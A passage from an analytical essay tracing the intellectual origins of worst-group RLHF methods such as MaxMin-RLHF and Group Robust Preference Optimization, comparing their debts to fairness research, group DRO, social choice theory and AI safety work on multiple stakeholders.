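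Jian and Yang's method has a similar component for pairs of answers. If up to 10% of labels may be wrong, training stops widening the reward difference between two answers once it reaches about 2.2. A model could be robust to wrong labels and reworded prompts and still give members of a minority answers they dislike.

Correcting for noise can even erase a minority. In the first section's example, a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% with opposite preferences produced a pooled frequency of 0.74. A dataset from the majority alone, with 20% of its labels flipped at random, would have exactly the same frequency. Jian and Yang compare their method with one called rDPO, which corrects for random flips. If a developer assumed a flip rate of 20%, the corrected estimate would be

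$$\frac{0.74-0.2}{1-2\times0.2}=0.9,$$

which is the majority's preference, with no trace of the minority's. Group labels, or several judgments from each annotator, can separate the two explanations.

### No reported use in deployed models

None of the papers on MaxMin-RLHF, Group Robust Preference Optimization, SharedRep-RLHF or the later designs reports a deployed model trained with a worst-group objective. Wang, Peters and their co-authors work at Apple, but they describe only research experiments, and their method doesn't maximize the lowest group reward. Companies seldom publish their full training objectives, so one may use a worst-group objective without saying so.

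*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that few public preference datasets have demographic information as detailed as PRISM's, which makes it hard to check or enforce representation in most RLHF. According to *MixDPO* (2026), Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness dataset has no demographic labels. Without such labels, a developer would have to infer the groups from annotators' choices.

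## What the methods took from fairness research and what from safety research

MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization have much the same objective as minimax fairness. They also address how one AI should serve many people, a question safety researchers had been asking since 2017. The 2024 researchers may have borrowed from one or both fields, drawn on an older source that both fields also used, such as social choice theory, or arrived at the same objective on their own. The evidence favors a different explanation for each method.

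### What the two papers cite

Chakraborty and colleagues credit the max-min objective to Sen in every version of their paper, citing the 2017 edition of his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The February 2024 version also had a section on DRO that cited work by Ben-Tal, Duchi and Sagawa, but the conference version has neither the section nor those citations. Ramesh and colleagues cite Sagawa and Oren for group DRO and do not mention Sen. They cite *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* for the origin of RLHF. Christiano and others published that paper in 2017, two years before researchers applied the approach to language models.

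| Cited work | MaxMin-RLHF, February 2024 | MaxMin-RLHF, conference version | Group Robust Preference Optimization, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen's book on social choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sagawa and colleagues on group DRO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hashimoto and colleagues on fairness without group labels | No | No | No |
| Papers defining equalized odds and similar criteria | No | No | No |
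| Christiano and others on learning from human preferences | No | No | Yes |
| Casper, Davies and colleagues on the limits of RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critch and Krueger on shared control (ARCHES) | No | No | No |

The documented link to fairness research is through group DRO, but Ramesh and colleagues present it without mentioning its connection to fairness. They describe Oren and colleagues' work as a way to make language models perform well on many topics, and say that Sagawa and colleagues applied theirs to vision problems. They also cite DoReMi, a 2023 method in which a small model learns how much weight each topic should get and a larger model then trains with those weights. They cite a 2016 paper by Namkoong and Duchi for the underlying algorithm.

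Ramesh and colleagues used tools from the researchers who had turned DRO into a fairness method, but took them from papers about other problems. Namkoong co-wrote Hashimoto and colleagues' 2018 paper on fairness, and Hashimoto co-wrote both group DRO papers.

Reference lists are an imperfect record of influence. The published version of Group Robust Preference Optimization cites *A roadmap to pluralistic alignment*, by Sorensen and others. The roadmap was probably not a source for the method, because Ramesh and colleagues had already presented the method in their May 2024 preprint without citing it. Neither version cites a paper on minimax fairness, but both thank Afroditi Papadaki for discussions. Papadaki had worked with Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro on minimax fairness in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data.

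### Borrowing, common descent or independent invention

Group Robust Preference Optimization borrows directly from robust optimization rather than from research on fairness criteria. The shared objective of helping the worst-off group is weak evidence of borrowing, since many people could think of it. Shared details that could easily have been different are stronger evidence. Ramesh and colleagues use the same exponential rule as Sagawa and colleagues to update the group weights and, like them, update the weights before the model. In a footnote, they describe the objective as the worst case over an uncertainty set of group mixtures. For the convergence proof, they adapt an analysis that Nemirovski and others published in 2009.

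MaxMin-RLHF shares little with group DRO except the objective. It trains for one group at a time and has no gradually changing weights. Chakraborty and colleagues could remove their derivation of the method from group DRO without changing the method itself, which suggests that they had added the derivation as a second justification, though the conference's page limit could also explain the cut. In May 2024 Ramesh and colleagues cited the paper under a title that included "Towards Equitable Alignment". The conference version's title omits those words, although its conclusion still refers to socially fair alignment.

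Sen is the better-documented source for MaxMin-RLHF. The method therefore shares an intellectual source with part of fairness research, since Hashimoto and colleagues appealed to Rawls's difference principle, which Sen had analyzed. The older source of Group Robust Preference Optimization is instead game theory. Ramesh and colleagues use a 1958 theorem by Maurice Sion to prove that their game between the policy and the group weights has an equilibrium. Diana and colleagues' algorithm for minimax fairness is also formulated as a game.

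Researchers can describe almost any preference-learning method in terms of social choice after the fact, so such a description is little evidence of where the method came from. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) interprets DPO as choosing a policy that does well in a tournament, where each comparison is a match between two outputs. But Rafailov and colleagues had derived DPO from the KL-penalized reward objective, without any tournament. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) discusses EM-DPO and MinMax-DPO under data quality, alongside noisy labels, though both methods aim to minimize the largest regret of any group and would fit equally well in a survey of fairness.

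MaxMin-RLHF resembles the work of Fickinger and colleagues, who wrote down the max-min objective in 2020, but it was most likely invented independently. Its conference version does not cite them, and no part of the method depends on their results.

### Why funding does not settle the question

The funding listed in the acknowledgements seems to point the other way. Chakraborty and colleagues, who credit Sen, list a US National Science Foundation grant marked FAI, the abbreviation for its program on fairness in AI. Ramesh and colleagues, whose paper has the closest ties to fairness algorithms, list support from ELSA, a European Union network on secure and safe AI.

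Both lists of funders are long. Chakraborty and colleagues also had money from a US defense program on protecting AI against deception, and faculty fellowships from Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan. ELSA supported one of Group Robust Preference Optimization's seven authors, and a Swiss center for automation research, a British research council and Google also provided funding. Such grants often support a researcher's work across several projects. They show that funders of both fields were willing to pay for this kind of research, but not which ideas the researchers used.

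### What came across from fairness research

The objective, the algorithm and the way of measuring success all have counterparts in fairness research. Ramesh and colleagues report the highest loss and the lowest accuracy among the groups, while Chakraborty and colleagues report reward-model accuracy separately for the majority and the minority. The first figure in each paper shows ordinary training favoring a majority and disadvantaging a minority.

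The word "minority" changed meaning between fairness research and preference learning. In the corrected proof of MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues find the two groups whose preferences are furthest apart, and call one of them the minority if it is also further than the other from the remaining groups. Suppose one group supplies 60% of the data and chooses the first answer with probability 0.9, while two groups with 20% each choose it with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. By this definition, the group with 60% of the data is the minority. Yet its preferences are the closest to the pooled probability of 0.6, so a single reward model would represent it better than the other two groups.

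MaxMin-RLHF protects groups rather than individuals. Chakraborty and colleagues describe Sen's egalitarian rule as maximizing the minimum utility of all individuals, but their objective uses the average reward of each group. Suppose the model's answers have a reward of 0.9 for nine of a group's ten members and 0 for the tenth, while the reward is 0.7 for every member of another group. The first group's average is 0.81, so MaxMin-RLHF would train the model to raise the second group's average, although the worst-off person is in the first group.

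Fairness researchers usually study groups that have faced discrimination or that the law protects. Ramesh and colleagues count company teams as groups, along with demographic and ethnic groups, and apply the same method to topics. This makes the method more widely useful, but it removes one of the reasons for giving the worst-off group priority. A sales team that dislikes a chatbot's style has a weaker claim to priority than a minority that gets worse medical advice. Ramesh and colleagues don't discuss whether people should have a say in how the developer divides them into groups.

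Other findings from fairness research did not come across:

- **Wrong or overlapping groups.** Wang, Guo and colleagues had shown in 2020 how unreliable labels weaken a fairness guarantee. Both 2024 methods assign each comparison to exactly one group, and neither paper tests what happens when the assignment is wrong.
- **Users who leave.** Hashimoto and colleagues had modeled people who abandon a system that serves them badly. The 2024 methods use a fixed set of comparisons. If a company collects its next set from the remaining users, neither method can protect a group that has left. Raising the lowest reward might keep such a group from leaving, but neither paper simulates this.
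- **Levelling down.** Ramesh and colleagues count a smaller gap between the best and worst countries as a success. Mittelstadt and colleagues had criticized this measure because it can hide levelling down. Ramesh and colleagues do plot each country's loss, which lets readers check. But neither method includes a rule for choosing between policies that are equally good for the worst-off group, as the fairness methods of Martinez, Diana and their colleagues do.

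Some of these omissions are normal for a first paper on a method. The missing tests matter more for MaxMin-RLHF because it infers its groups and could put people in the wrong one without the developer noticing.

### What came from safety research

RLHF came largely from researchers who worked on AI safety. Ramesh and colleagues trace its use in language models from a 2017 paper by Christiano and others through papers by Ziegler and others (2019), Stiennon and others (2020), and Ouyang and others (2022). Christiano co-wrote all four. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers, and Jan Leike co-wrote the 2022 paper. Critch and Krueger's review of AI safety agendas includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), led by Amodei, and *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), led by Leike. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the three later RLHF papers but not the 2017 one.

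They also often cite *The Alignment Problem* (2020), Brian Christian's book for general readers, as a source on RLHF. The book covers both the COMPAS dispute and learning from human preferences, so they knew at least one work that discusses fairness and safety together.

RLHF's formula for turning comparisons into rewards comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Bradley and Terry, not from safety research. RLHF also belongs to a different branch of safety research from the work on shared control. ARCHES lists preference learning under single/single delegation, which involves one stakeholder and one system. The 2024 researchers adapted a tool from that branch to serve several groups, apparently without using the research on several principals.

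The criticism of relying on a single reward has mixed origins. Casper, Davies and colleagues made it in 2023, but Chakraborty and colleagues cite them for it only in an appendix. In the main text, Chakraborty and colleagues rely on research about annotation. Aroyo and Welty called it a myth in 2015 that each crowdsourced question has one true answer, and later researchers studied how annotators' identities and beliefs affect their labels. Chakraborty and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Santurkar, Hashimoto and others, which found that language models' opinions differed substantially from those of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

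Ramesh and colleagues, by contrast, cite the paper by Casper, Davies and colleagues as an overview of RLHF and for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. The paper is therefore not a documented source of their concern for minorities.

### How the methods compare with the agenda for shared control

Critch and Krueger proposed five directions for research on several stakeholders who rely on one system. The 2024 methods contribute directly to only one of them.

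| Direction | MaxMin-RLHF | Group Robust Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping discussions private from the system | Not addressed; training needs a record of who made each comparison | Not addressed; the prompt names the group |
| Modeling how a committee decides | Learns what each group prefers, not how groups reach a decision | Same |
| Settling disagreements about facts | Treats them as differences in preference | Same |
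| Finding plans that everyone can accept | Gives everyone the same compromise | Gives each group its own answer |
| Sharing control over whether the system runs | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Treating factual disagreements as preferences could train a model to favor false beliefs. Suppose a fifth of annotators wrongly believe that a common medicine is dangerous, and prefer answers that warn against it. MaxMin-RLHF could sort them into their own cluster and train the policy to give the warning more often, because they would otherwise be the worst-off group. Critch and Krueger would first try to settle the dispute. They cite a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that two people who start with the same beliefs and reason perfectly must agree once their current opinions are common knowledge. A later result by Scott Aaronson gives a procedure that brings their estimates within $\varepsilon$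 of each other after they exchange about $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, or roughly 100 bits for a difference of 0.1. Real annotators don't start with the same beliefs, so the theorems are only a starting point. A record of which answer someone preferred also doesn't include their reasons, so a developer can't use it to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual taste.

MaxMin-RLHF comes closest to the agenda in finding a compromise, but some groups might not accept that compromise. In the first section's example, the max-min policy always gives answer C, which is worth 0.6 to both groups. Suppose the majority could train its own model and get 0.7 after training costs, while the minority's best alternative is worth 0.1. The majority would then leave. If the shared model instead gave A a quarter of the time and C otherwise, the majority would get 0.7 and the minority 0.45, so neither would gain by leaving.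 Paid annotators, unlike the nations in Critch's original example, have no such alternative to the shared model.

Critch and Krueger also wanted stakeholders not to regret giving the system honest information, and suggested looking to auctions that reward truthful bids. Neither 2024 method includes an incentive for honesty. A group's weight in training gives its members no power over the finished model, which only the developer can change or shut down.

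### Whether the debt to safety research is larger than the citations show

One can argue that safety research deserves much more credit. Without RLHF there would have been no reward model to fit for each group and no DPO loss to reweight. Ideas also spread without citations, through colleagues, talks and blog posts. In 2020 Critch and Krueger had proposed systems that take in the beliefs and values of several users, and Fickinger and colleagues had published the max-min formula. Weighting groups of comparisons also had a precedent within RLHF. Ramesh and colleagues point to a 2022 paper from Anthropic, a company founded to work on AI safety, in which Bai and others used a parameter to balance the losses on helpfulness and harmlessness data. On this view, the 2024 methods were a natural next step within alignment research, and group DRO supplied only a convenient way to carry it out.

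The argument holds for RLHF but not for the priority given to the worst-off group. Every method that learns from preferences in this way draws on RLHF, including those that maximize the average, so RLHF can't explain why these two prioritize the worst-off group instead. Safety researchers working on problems with several principals had mostly preferred plain or weighted sums of rewards. Bai and others balanced two kinds of behavior, not groups of people, and their parameter did not respond to which group was doing worse.

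Group Robust Preference Optimization documents a contact with minimax fairness, through discussions with Papadaki. Neither paper documents a similar contact with the research on several principals, though either field could have had unrecorded influence. In 2020 Critch and Krueger classed fairness among present-day "non-safety issues" that might later matter for humanity's survival.

Researchers had applied group DRO to image recognition and toxic comments without RLHF, and could have applied it to other models of human judgment. Ramesh and colleagues would have needed a different algorithm without group DRO. Chakraborty and colleagues needed less from robust optimization, since Sen's rule was enough to state their objective and they could optimize it with the standard RLHF algorithm. Both teams took most of the training procedure they modified from safety research, but their reason for modifying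 it to favor the worst-off group came mainly from elsewhere.
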